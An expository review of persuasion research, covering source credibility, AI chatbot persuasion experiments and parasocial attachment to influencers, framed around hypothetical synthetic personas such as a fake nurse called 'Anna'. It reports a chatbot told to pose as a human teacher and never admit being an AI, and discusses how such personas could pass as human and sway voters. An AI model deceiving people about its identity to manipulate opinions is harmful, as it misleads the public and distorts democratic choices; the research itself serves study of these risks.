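share of variation = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

Who signed the message explains about 4 percent of the variation between people when the effect is 0.42 SD, and a little over 1 percent when it is 0.23 SD. A shift of 10 points is still large for persuasion, so the small percentages don't mean the effect is small. Pairings as extreme as Oppenheimer and Pravda raise both figures.

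The credible source's advantage depended strongly on what people already thought, which the average does not show. The next table gives this advantage in SDs, with the later measurement in brackets.

| | Low or moderate knowledge of the topic | High knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| **No prior attitude** | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.46 (0.29) |
| **Prior attitude** | 0.33 (0.19) | 0.24 (0.16) |

Dual-process theories predict that people rely more on the speaker when they think less. Kumkale and colleagues found this pattern only among people who had no prior attitude and could not easily form one from the message or from what they knew. Knowledge made a significant difference in the top row but not in the bottom row. Repetition followed a similar pattern. Among people with no prior attitude, the source effect was 0.78 SD when they met the message once and 0.53 SD when they met it repeatedly,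 a difference just short of significance. Among people who already had an attitude, the personal relevance of the topic made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with Chaiken's results. The pooled studies do not include her 1980 experiments because the published statistics were insufficient.

Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people base a judgement on whatever seems most valid to them. Someone with a settled view on abortion can rely on that view, while someone hearing about a new vaccine for the first time has very little to go on besides the source. On this account, Emily Hart's captions about abortion and deportation made poor use of her persona as a nurse, at least for changing minds. The persona would have been better suited to persuading people about an unfamiliar drug or an unknown candidate for local office.

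The effect also faded fastest in the group where it had been largest, people with no prior attitude and little knowledge. Among them, the credible source lost 0.39 SD of its advantage by the second measurement. Messages with no named source lost only 0.07 SD of their effect over a similar period. This suggests that people had used the source as a shortcut and retained little to support their opinion, as the theories predict.

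However, these comparisons are between experiments, which did not assign participants' prior attitudes. Coders inferred those attitudes from the topic, assuming that people had views on gun control but not on a fictitious product. These topics also differ in many other ways. Kumkale and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants noticed no difference in credibility. The average of 0.42 SD is therefore the effect of a difference that people perceived, and a fake nurse whom people find unconvincing should have a smaller effect.

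More recent work with online news has found a similar effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Heinbach and colleagues with a made-up article about superfoods. Readers' attitudes changed more when the article seemed to come from the website of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, than from that of the tabloid Bild.

### Credibility that the experimenter creates

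Real names carry associations beyond credibility. A Yale student in 1951 who read the word "Pravda" would also have thought of communism and of the positions Pravda usually took. An experimenter who replaces Pravda with Oppenheimer changes credibility and these other associations together, and can't tell which of them caused any difference in persuasion.

Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2023), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, dealt with the problem by inventing a news outlet. They randomly varied how credible they made it look to participants, then gave them opinion articles under its name. Participants trusted the outlet more when it was portrayed as more credible, and the difference was still detectable up to ten days later. The effect on persuasion was less consistent, with some evidence that the added credibility made articles more persuasive on more partisan topics, but not on a less partisan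 one. This is not what one would expect from the older meta-analysis, since people are more likely to have settled views on partisan topics.

This is probably the closest analogue to an AI persona among experiments that predate them. Anna also begins with no reputation, and everything her followers know about her comes from her operator. In both cases, any extra persuasion has to come from trust that somebody manufactured. The mixed result suggests that it is easier to make people trust an invented source than to change their minds by using it. The analogy is limited because an outlet has no personal life, such as Anna's dog and night shifts, and because participants read a description of its reputation instead of watching it develop. Chaiken's administrator was a person, but he had only one interview in which to become likeable to participants.

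### Celebrities and vaccines in Indonesia

In *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023) studied the question outside the classroom. In 2015 and 2016 they ran a vaccination campaign on Twitter with 37 Indonesian celebrities and 9 organisations, who together had more than 11 million followers. The celebrities included musicians, actors, television personalities and motivational speakers. Another 1,032 ordinary people, mostly students, took part. All the participants let the researchers post from their accounts, choosing texts at random from 550 approved by the Ministry of Health.

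A celebrity's message may spread widely just because a quarter of a million people see it. To separate this reach from the effect of the celebrity's name, Alatas and colleagues used the way Twitter displayed retweets. Anyone who received a retweet saw the names of the original author and the person who had passed it on to them directly, but not of anyone in between.

Suppose a singer posts a message about the polio vaccine. Her fan Budi retweets it, and his friend Sari sees both the singer's name and Budi's. If instead a student called Joko posts the message, the singer retweets it, and Budi then retweets it, Sari sees only Joko's name and Budi's. The message passes through the singer both times, and Sari is equally far from her in the network, but Sari knows the singer was involved only in the first case. Twitter showed posts in strict chronological order in those months, so no algorithm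 could have favoured the singer's version.

People in Sari's position liked or retweeted the message 72 percent more often when they could see that it came from a celebrity. This comparison could be biased because Budi chooses what to retweet, and fans who pass on a singer's own words may have different friends from fans who pass on a student's. Alatas and colleagues therefore made some participants' accounts retweet messages at random. The estimated effect was at least as large in this randomized comparison, but with far fewer observations it was not statistically significant (p = 0.119).

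The singer's direct followers see her name whether she writes a message or retweets it, so comparing their reactions isolates the effect of authorship. They liked or retweeted messages three times as often when she appeared to have written them. Alatas and colleagues combine the two results and attribute 66 percent of the celebrity effect to authorship. Roughly, they set the response to an ordinary message at 1, then attribute the increase from 1 to 1.7 to the celebrity's involvement and the increase from 1.7 to 3 to authorship.

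That split is less certain than the two results behind it. The 72 percent comes from people who saw the celebrity named as the author, so it already includes some effect of authorship. The threefold difference is measured against a message the celebrity had visibly retweeted, rather than an ordinary message. Authorship clearly matters a good deal, but two thirds is a rough figure.

None of the celebrities wrote these messages. They chose between formal and casual Indonesian and could veto a text, though none did, but they could not edit it. When they were "speaking in their own voice", a researcher's software was posting a ministry's sentence under their name. A synthetic persona can appear as the author of a message in the same way.

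Citing a medical source, such as the Ministry of Health's account, reduced retweets by 27 percent, a result only just significant at the usual level (p = 0.048). This need not contradict the classroom experiments, where credible sources helped, because retweets measure sharing rather than belief. People may pass on a message because they like the singer or want to look public-spirited, and they may accept a message without passing it on. One explanation Alatas and colleagues suggest is that people share things partly to show that they can recognise good information, and a citation takes away that opportunity. If that is right, a citation could make a claim more convincing but less widely shared.

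The experiment also provides some evidence about amplifiers. Giving a message between one and fifteen extra retweets from participants' accounts had no detectable effect on how many other people retweeted it. But fifteen extra retweets is very few for a celebrity's post, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of a botnet with thousands of accounts.

### What people said on the telephone

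Alatas and colleagues surveyed 2,441 followers of the participating accounts by telephone to find out whether the campaign had any effect beyond Twitter. They had randomly chosen which celebrities would tweet before the survey and which after it, so two people who followed the same number of these celebrities could have seen quite different numbers of messages before being surveyed.

The effects of seeing about 15 more messages were modest and uncertain. The share of respondents who had heard of the campaign's hashtag rose by roughly a fifth, from a base of about 8 percent (p = 0.056). The share who knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines rose by 4 percent, from a base of 58 percent. This fact matters there because of a rumour that vaccines contain pig products. Neither increase was statistically significant, and answers to the other three kinds of factual question did not improve.

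Respondents also reported more recent vaccinations among their friends, up 16 percent on a base of 35 percent, with smaller, less certain increases for neighbours and relatives. They reported no clear change in vaccinating their own children, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. Some of the increase among friends could come from more talk about vaccination rather than more vaccinations, since people who talk about it hear of more cases.

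More importantly for source effects, the survey compared people who had seen more of the campaign with people who had seen less, and no group received the same number of messages from unknown students instead. Even if all the gains were real, the survey could not show whether fame or the information produced them.

### Captive readers and short acquaintances

Hovland and Weiss warned that their findings applied to a captive audience. Their students read each article through and signed it to confirm that they had finished. Outside a classroom, people may not notice the source at all. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* tested notices encouraging stair use in a field study at a university residence. Some notices were attributed to a leading medical journal and a doctor, and others to Facebook and a student. The attribution made no difference to how well the notices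 worked. Residents may not have read as far as the attribution, or may have assumed that any notice the university had approved was sound.

Participants also usually had only brief contact with the source. In 72 percent of the data sets that Kumkale and colleagues collected, participants received the message only once, and they often knew only the source's name or a short description. The participants were university students in 88 percent of the data sets used in the sleeper-effect analysis. These experiments can show that labelling a source as trustworthy changes what such participants tell a researcher, soon afterwards, about a topic the researcher chose. They provide almost no evidence about a source whom people have chosen to follow for months. Self-reports may also overstate persuasion, because participants can guess what an experiment is about and give the answers they think the researcher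 wants. Chaiken used a disguised telephone call to try to avoid this problem.

In their Yale experiment, Hovland and Weiss also chose sources who could plausibly have argued either side of each question. They expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a cause are so closely associated that thinking of one brings the other to mind. Accounts like Emily Hart's, which post about the same few causes every day, seem much closer to that case than to a physicist's byline on a single article about submarines.

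## Experiments that separate speaker from argument when the persuader is an AI

Hovland and Weiss could attribute the same article to Oppenheimer or Pravda, but they couldn't have both sources hold the same conversation with each student. Researchers can come close to this with a language model by giving it the same instructions throughout, telling half the participants that it is an expert and the other half that it is a machine, and letting it respond to what each person says.

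### One chatbot under several names

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported idea that they believed. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and told others they were talking to an expert. In half the conversations, the model also used a more human-like tone. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 12 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 6 for other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone significantly changed the size of the drop.

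This result means little if participants saw through the cover story. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) reports that, in answer to a follow-up question, 45 percent of the "expert" group described their partner as human and 21 percent mentioned that it might be an AI. So fewer than half clearly believed they were talking to a person. If the label only works on those who believe it, an extra 4 points of persuasion among them would raise the group's average by less than 2 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Dolan adds that beliefs fell by similar amounts among participants who thought their partner was human. This is somewhat reassuring, although people who believe a cover story may differ from those who don't.

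Both labels were also respectable, and an expert and an AI tool are much closer in credibility than Oppenheimer and Pravda were in 1951. Boissin told Dolan that source effects may well matter elsewhere but "were not a limiting factor" in this setting. In Goel's experiment, the human expert label did increase persuasion, which suggests that even the comparison between an expert and an AI tool isn't settled.

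Chen and colleagues gave their chatbot a fuller identity. One version posed as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, and they instructed it never to say it was an AI. The other introduced itself as Claude, an AI assistant. Both had the same list of arguments for lower college fees and the same advice about listening and showing compassion. The two versions were equally persuasive at first, and five weeks later the difference was still only 0.018 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.038.

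Chen and colleagues, however, report no check on whether participants believed Nicole was real, and in their published materials her greeting begins with "AI Assistant", just before she says that she is a teacher. If participants saw that label, the experiment compared two chatbots that were both identified as AI. Nicole also typically wrote less than Claude, 233 words compared with 286, so she may have been slightly more persuasive per word, or Claude's extra words may have added nothing.

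### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with people on film. In the first experiment, the chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. The second, with 5,267 participants and three political issues, compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements moved people slightly further, by 0.059 points on the five-point scale, but the share of people who ended up on the intended side did not differ.

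Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of persuading one voter as the cost of reaching a person divided by the chance that the message changes that person's mind.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
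| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper almost entirely because of the third column. In the experiment, the video and the chatbot each had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive in a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would persuade 0.7 percent of viewers, at about $7 per person persuaded.

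The chatbot would probably lose some of its effect too. Of the Meta users who opened a conversation in return for a dollar, 59 percent said nothing. A persona with thousands of followers wouldn't have to buy every conversation, so we can't learn much from either set of figures about what Anna would cost to run.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies found by May 2025 and estimated an average difference of 0.02 SD between AI and human persuaders, which is indistinguishable from zero. Seven newer models later outperformed standard campaign advertisements in the two experiments reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

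### When the chatbot seems to belong to the other side

Giving a chatbot a human name may do little to make it more persuasive, but a reputation for political bias can make it less so. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example about rent control or trade deficits. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

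Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed 28 percent of the effect (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. A milder warning about the other party's data reduced the effect nearly as much. Both warnings reduced it more than a notice that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction, so participants were reacting to whose side ChatGPT seemed to be on.

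The difference between 1.20 and 0.86 is about 0.24 SD, a little over half the average source effect in the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues. That is a large effect for a warning of a few sentences about a familiar product. The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which fits the "defence" motive that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe. If they had been using "biased source" as a shortcut, they might have disengaged instead. The warning also changed the conversation, because ChatGPT had to answer more objections. Some of the 28 percent may therefore come from what people and the chatbot said to each other after the warning.

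Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and opinion separately. They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' positions on the issue didn't detectably change in any version, even though a chatbot that shared their party but disagreed with them should have been persuasive if people defer to their own group.

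Their feelings about the parties did change. People whose chatbot agreed with them felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party, on a 0 to 100 scale, if the chatbot came from that party rather than their own. They also thought its members' views on the issue were about 11 points closer to their own. Nearly all such differences had vanished a month later. The conversations lasted at most four exchanges, and the chatbot had instructions to stay civil, so this is a weak test of how well a determined partisan persona could change opinions. It does show that an artificial party member can change how someone sees a real party without persuading them on the issue, which may be all that some operators want. A persona that makes the other side look extreme could presumably have the opposite effect, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

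### Openness without persuasion

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people were more open to opposing views when those views seemed to come from an AI. This is compatible with the null results for Claude and Nicole because openness and attitude change are different outcomes. Someone can consider an argument fairly and still find it weak. Closer attention to a weak argument can even reduce agreement, as in the 1983 experiment with the attractive speaker.

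The two outcomes can also differ because of how experiments work. Greater openness should matter most when people decide whether to listen at all. Paid participants have already agreed to have the conversation, whichever label it carries, so much of the benefit of openness cannot appear in the results. On a social network, where people can leave whenever they like, greater openness might bring an opposing view a larger audience.

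If that is right, an operator who presents Anna as human may gain the trust that people place in nurses, but loses whatever extra patience her political opponents would have shown towards a machine.

### Claims, training and personal details

Experiments on content have produced larger differences. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants in total. The experiments used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and measured opinions on a 0 to 100 scale before and after each conversation.

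Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with the fitted trend implying a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two freely available models achieved without it.

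They also varied the models' instructions. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two methods that sound better suited to a friendly persona, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

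Personalisation added little. Models persuaded people by 8.5 points without it, and by 0.43 points more on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) when given a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. But these experiments tailored only the argument to the listener. An operator who creates a conservative nurse for conservative readers is tailoring the speaker, which might work better or worse.

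The best explanation Hackenburg and colleagues found for the differences between methods was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

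When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. Telling a recent version of GPT-4o to focus on information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the extra persuasion, since explicitly telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

### World champions and a slower machine

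*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI models competed with ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass for charities, and 56 debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, and the best performer won £1,000.

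The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British political issues, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuader | Shift in percentage points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

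For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent. Their persuasion improved by 1.0 point over their earlier results, which could easily be chance. At the rate of 0.3 points per claim from the 2025 experiments, 1.6 extra claims should have gained them only half a point, so this result isn't strong evidence against claim density.

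The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It had been answering in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took around a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

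Across the human and AI groups, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasion. That figure is based on 13 group averages, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims on its own. The slower AI also differed from the fast one in length and delay. On the figures above, it made 12 claims, well over twice as many as the coached debaters, but was only as persuasive as they were. Each of the debaters' claims may therefore have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or seemed more worth listening to.

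Participants in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues talked to an unnamed stranger. They weren't told whether it was a human or an AI, and they weren't asked to guess. The experiment therefore compares whole conversations, including whatever impression the writing gave of the writer, and doesn't measure the effect of giving the partner an identity.

The experiment does give an idea of how much persuasiveness an AI would lose by passing as human. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one, but it was less persuasive. A chatbot posing as Anna would also have to reply slowly in private messages, because a real nurse can't type 294 words in under a second. The delay would make it about 4 points less persuasive, and Anna's identity would have to make up for that loss. Her public posts wouldn't need the delay, since nobody can see how long they took to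 write.

In a final experiment, the AI was also better at raising money. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic, so text alone can evidently give an impression of warmth, even from an unnamed partner.

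### What was left months later

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again after 5 to 10 months, most of the change in opinion had faded. Of those contacted, 2,782 answered. In the conversations with follow-up answers, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

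Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o retained between 36 and 42 percent of their effect after a month. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested retained a little over half after five weeks. The issues and models differed, so these figures aren't points on a single decay curve, but they are all consistent with an effect that fades over several months.

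An operator who wants to influence a vote in November gets little from one excellent conversation in February, whereas a persona like Anna can bring the subject up every week. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated contact would sustain the effect, add to it or just annoy people.

### Taking the evidence away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed or changed one feature of AI conversations at a time to find out what makes them reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In the standard version, GPT-4 argued against a theory the participant had named, and belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0 to 100 scale.

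| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to use no evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse. Even telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. Most of these comparisons could detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality could still have a smaller effect. In a second experiment, with 903 participants, a single message written for each participant's belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

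The version without evidence is the most informative one for personas because the AI relied on analogies, stories and feelings instead, while still telling participants that their theory was false. In 91 percent of its opening messages, it asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It built rapport as well as the standard version did, according to the language model that rated the messages. This version reduced belief by 3.8 points, but some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since people in the second experiment who chatted about an unrelated topic became 1.4 points less sure of their theory.

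Short replies worked at least as well as long ones here, although the slowed AI was less persuasive. The size of the cuts may explain the difference. The short version reduced the number of claims per conversation by about a third, from 26 to 18, whereas slowing the AI reduced it by two thirds, from 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues plot claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, and on that scale the first cut is only about a third as large as the second. If the slowed AI lost 4.2 points because it made fewer claims, the short version should have lost around 1.5, too little for this experiment to detect. Another possibility, which Costello and colleagues favour, is that having the right piece of counterevidence matters more than having a lot of it.

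Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the conversation worked better on those who trusted AI more, by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. People with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points, so trust isn't necessary. But if the relationship is a straight line, someone at the top of the scale would move about 13 points further than someone at the bottom, which is as much as the average effect of the whole conversation, though few people are at either end. The experiments also didn't assign trust at random, so trusting people may simply be easier to persuade.

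### Writing like a Republican

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a message persuades better in the voice of the reader's own party, using a sample of 4,955 Americans. They asked GPT-4 to write short messages in the language of a committed Democrat or Republican, for and against vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants and the claim that US elections are rigged. Readers saw messages in the voice of their own party, the other party or neither.

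Messages whose voice matched the reader beat mismatched ones by an average of 1.7 points when they argued for a position and 0.6 when they argued against one, but both differences could be due to chance. Matched messages were also no better overall than ordinary ones from GPT-4.

A matching voice had a clear benefit over a mismatched one in two of the six combinations of issue and side. It added 4.3 points to messages claiming that elections are rigged and 3.7 points to messages against vaccine mandates. Both results hold after correcting for six comparisons, although it isn't obvious why these two combinations should differ from the rest. Someone running a deceptive persona might well choose these subjects.

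The test was weaker than it sounds, because readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to mention its party, since earlier work had found that party labels alone persuade people. An account like Emily Hart's had no such restriction and displayed its politics in nearly every picture. The instructions also changed the arguments, not just the voice, so a worse argument might have offset any gain from a matched message sounding familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's partisans may have come across as stereotypes.

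One side result shows how uncertain readers had become about authorship by late 2023. Given eight possible authors, readers of GPT-4's messages chose "an AI language model" about 22 percent of the time, while 25 percent of people who had read only messages by human consultants chose it.

### Does it hardly matter who is speaking?

These results suggest that when the persuader is a stranger with a respectable label and the conversation is full of evidence, the message persuades people and the persona adds little. Boissin and colleagues come close to making this a general claim when they write that AI persuasion "succeeds by generating compelling messages". There are several reasons to doubt that it holds generally.

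None of these experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with a speaker whom the participants already admired. Removing the evidence and reasoning cut the effect on conspiracy beliefs by about two thirds, while the warning about political bias cut the effect on economic beliefs by 28 percent. These figures don't show that content matters more than twice as much as the speaker, because the first experiment removed nearly all of the argument's content, while the second only showed people a short notice about a chatbot many of them already used.

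Claims and trust are also hard to separate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could barely tell which partners were misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In the Bayesian model, an unverified claim from a source with no credibility shouldn't change anyone's beliefs, so people who accept claims they haven't checked must be giving the speaker some credit or treating a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

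So claim density may work by drawing on the trust people already have in a polite, fluent stranger. Each claim might be more persuasive coming from a more trusted speaker, in which case the effects of identity and content would multiply. It's equally possible that people already trust a fluent stranger almost as much as they would trust any speaker, which would explain why calling the chatbot an expert added so little. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying both the number of claims and how much people trust the speaker, as in the two-by-two design described at the start. None of the experiments here did that.

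The choice of topics also favours content. The moon landings, rent control and British policy have a great deal of public evidence about them, and language models have been trained on most of it, whereas Anna's claim about what she saw on her ward has none. The AI that had to argue without facts could still tell stories, but as a declared AI it had no experience of working on a ward or with patients to draw on.

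The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers, and the political conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message from an AI moved people by 6 or 7 points, and a conversation added about 3 more. Most of Anna's posts would be much shorter than 200 words, with room for perhaps one claim. Dual-process theories predict that identity matters most under these conditions, which the experiments with AI persuaders have hardly tested.

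Finally, the persuaders were all strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a lot of persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, and that messages from friends can be unusually effective. They say the AI's lead over human strangers may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. They have in mind human rivals such as friends and doctors, but an AI persona with eight months of posts could have some of a friend's advantages while making all the same claims the AI did.

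## Research on attachment to media figures and AI companions

In 1956, the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl tried to explain why people felt they knew television hosts they had never met. The host looked into the camera, chatted as if someone had answered, and came back at the same time every week. Horton and Wohl called this one-sided closeness parasocial interaction, and they called the performer a "persona". One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman, a fictional character voiced by an actress, spoke to each lonely man as though he were the only one listening.

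The word now covers both a momentary feeling and a lasting bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of both from earlier work. It describes the feeling as a sense of mutual awareness, in which a viewer feels noticed by the performer, and the bond as psychologically similar to a relationship between people who meet. A single video in which Anna looks into the camera might produce the feeling, while her operator posts for eight months to produce the bond.

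Researchers measure this attachment with questionnaires. Many of the questions come from a 1985 scale about local television newscasters and have changed little. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Social media influencers inspire collective action through strong relationships* describes a recent study that asked followers how far they agreed with statements about an influencer, such as wanting to meet the influencer face to face or feeling as comfortable with them as with a friend. Each follower's attachment score is the average of their answers. It measures how strongly the follower feels at the time, so a new fan can score as high as one who has followed for years. Someone who feels comfortable with a person probably trusts them as well, so measures of attachment and credibility will correlate partly because their questions overlap.

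### Surveys of people who already follow someone

Harff surveyed 1,312 female followers of two influencers who post about sustainability. The survey tested a model in which followers grow attached to an influencer who seems trustworthy and similar to themselves, and the attachment then makes them more interested in politics. Dolan (2022), in *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers' persuasive power, study suggests*, describes research in which attachment comes first and makes the influencer more credible, and the added credibility makes them more persuasive. Both could be true of the same follower, but a survey taken once can't show whether trust or attachment came first, because either order produces the same correlation.

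Attachment and agreement can also be correlated without any persuasion. Suppose Anna has 1,000 followers, and 500 of them doubted the vaccine before they found her. Doubters like her tone, so 60 percent of them grow attached to her, compared with 20 percent of the others. She changes no one's mind. Her attached followers are then 300 doubters and 100 others, so 75 percent of them doubt the vaccine. Among the 600 unattached followers, 200 doubt it, or 33 percent. A survey would show a 42-point gap, entirely because doubters were more likely to become attached.

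Dekoninck and Schmuck (2024), in *The "greenfluence"*, surveyed 576 Germans aged 16 to 25 once and followed another sample over two waves, with 496 people in the second. In both studies, those who followed influencers who talk about the environment were more politically engaged. With a second wave, researchers can show that following came before a rise in engagement, but they can't rule out that young people who were already becoming more political sought out such accounts.

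### An influencer asks people to act together

Merz and von Sikorski (2025), in *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions*, used a stronger design, with two experiments and a field study totaling 2,960 participants. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary that gives the attachment questions, participants in the experiments saw an influencer's posts about protecting the climate. For some participants, chosen at random, the posts included a message about what people can achieve together, such as "Together we can make a real difference!" The researchers then asked whether participants believed in collective action, whether they intended to take part in it, and how attached they felt to the influencer.

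In the experiments, the message strengthened beliefs and intentions only among people with a strong attachment, as one would expect if attachment amplifies a message. This is better evidence than a survey because participants were randomly assigned to see the message, but their attachment was not randomized. Attached followers of a climate influencer may care more about the climate or read the posts more carefully, and either could make them more responsive to the same message from anyone. Participants also answered the attachment questions after seeing the posts. If an inspiring message made some people warm to the influencer, they would be counted as strongly attached partly because the message worked on them, and comparing the groups would exaggerate the role of attachment.

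In the field study, a real influencer posted Instagram stories with the same kind of message and invited followers to fill in a survey. Some had missed the stories, some had seen one, and some had seen several. This time, seeing the message was associated with stronger belief in collective action among followers in general, and the difference was larger among those who had seen it more than once. That fits the idea that repetition makes a familiar account more persuasive, but it could also be that people who watch every story were already the keenest followers.

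None of the three studies compared the influencer with a stranger who posted the same words, so it is unclear whether the source made a difference. The studies also measured confidence and intentions rather than opinions, and someone can become more willing to join a climate march without changing their opinion about the climate.

*The political relevance of social media influencers*, a doctoral dissertation (Merz, 2026), concludes that what people learn from an influencer depends mainly on the content, while how informed they feel also depends on who delivers it. It also concludes that effects on political participation depend more on how close people feel to the influencer, but this finding may well rest on the same three studies, so it shouldn't count as independent support. If these conclusions hold for synthetic personas, Anna's followers would learn no more from her posts than from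 a leaflet with the same content, but they might feel better informed and might be more willing to turn up somewhere because she asked.

Studies of real friends give a rough idea of how much attachment can affect behaviour. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, users of the app Outvote texted their friends urging them to vote. The statistician Aaron Schein and colleagues used a randomised feature of the app to estimate that a friend's message raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Texts to strangers have usually had effects ranging from undetectable to about 3 points. These figures come from separate experiments with different people and messages, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of the effect of friendship.

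Getting a friend to vote is also different from persuading them to support another candidate. Most people already think they ought to vote, and a friend's text reminds them to do it, perhaps with the prospect of an awkward question the next day. Anna could send the same reminder and ask the same question, but she would have to take her followers' word for whether they voted.

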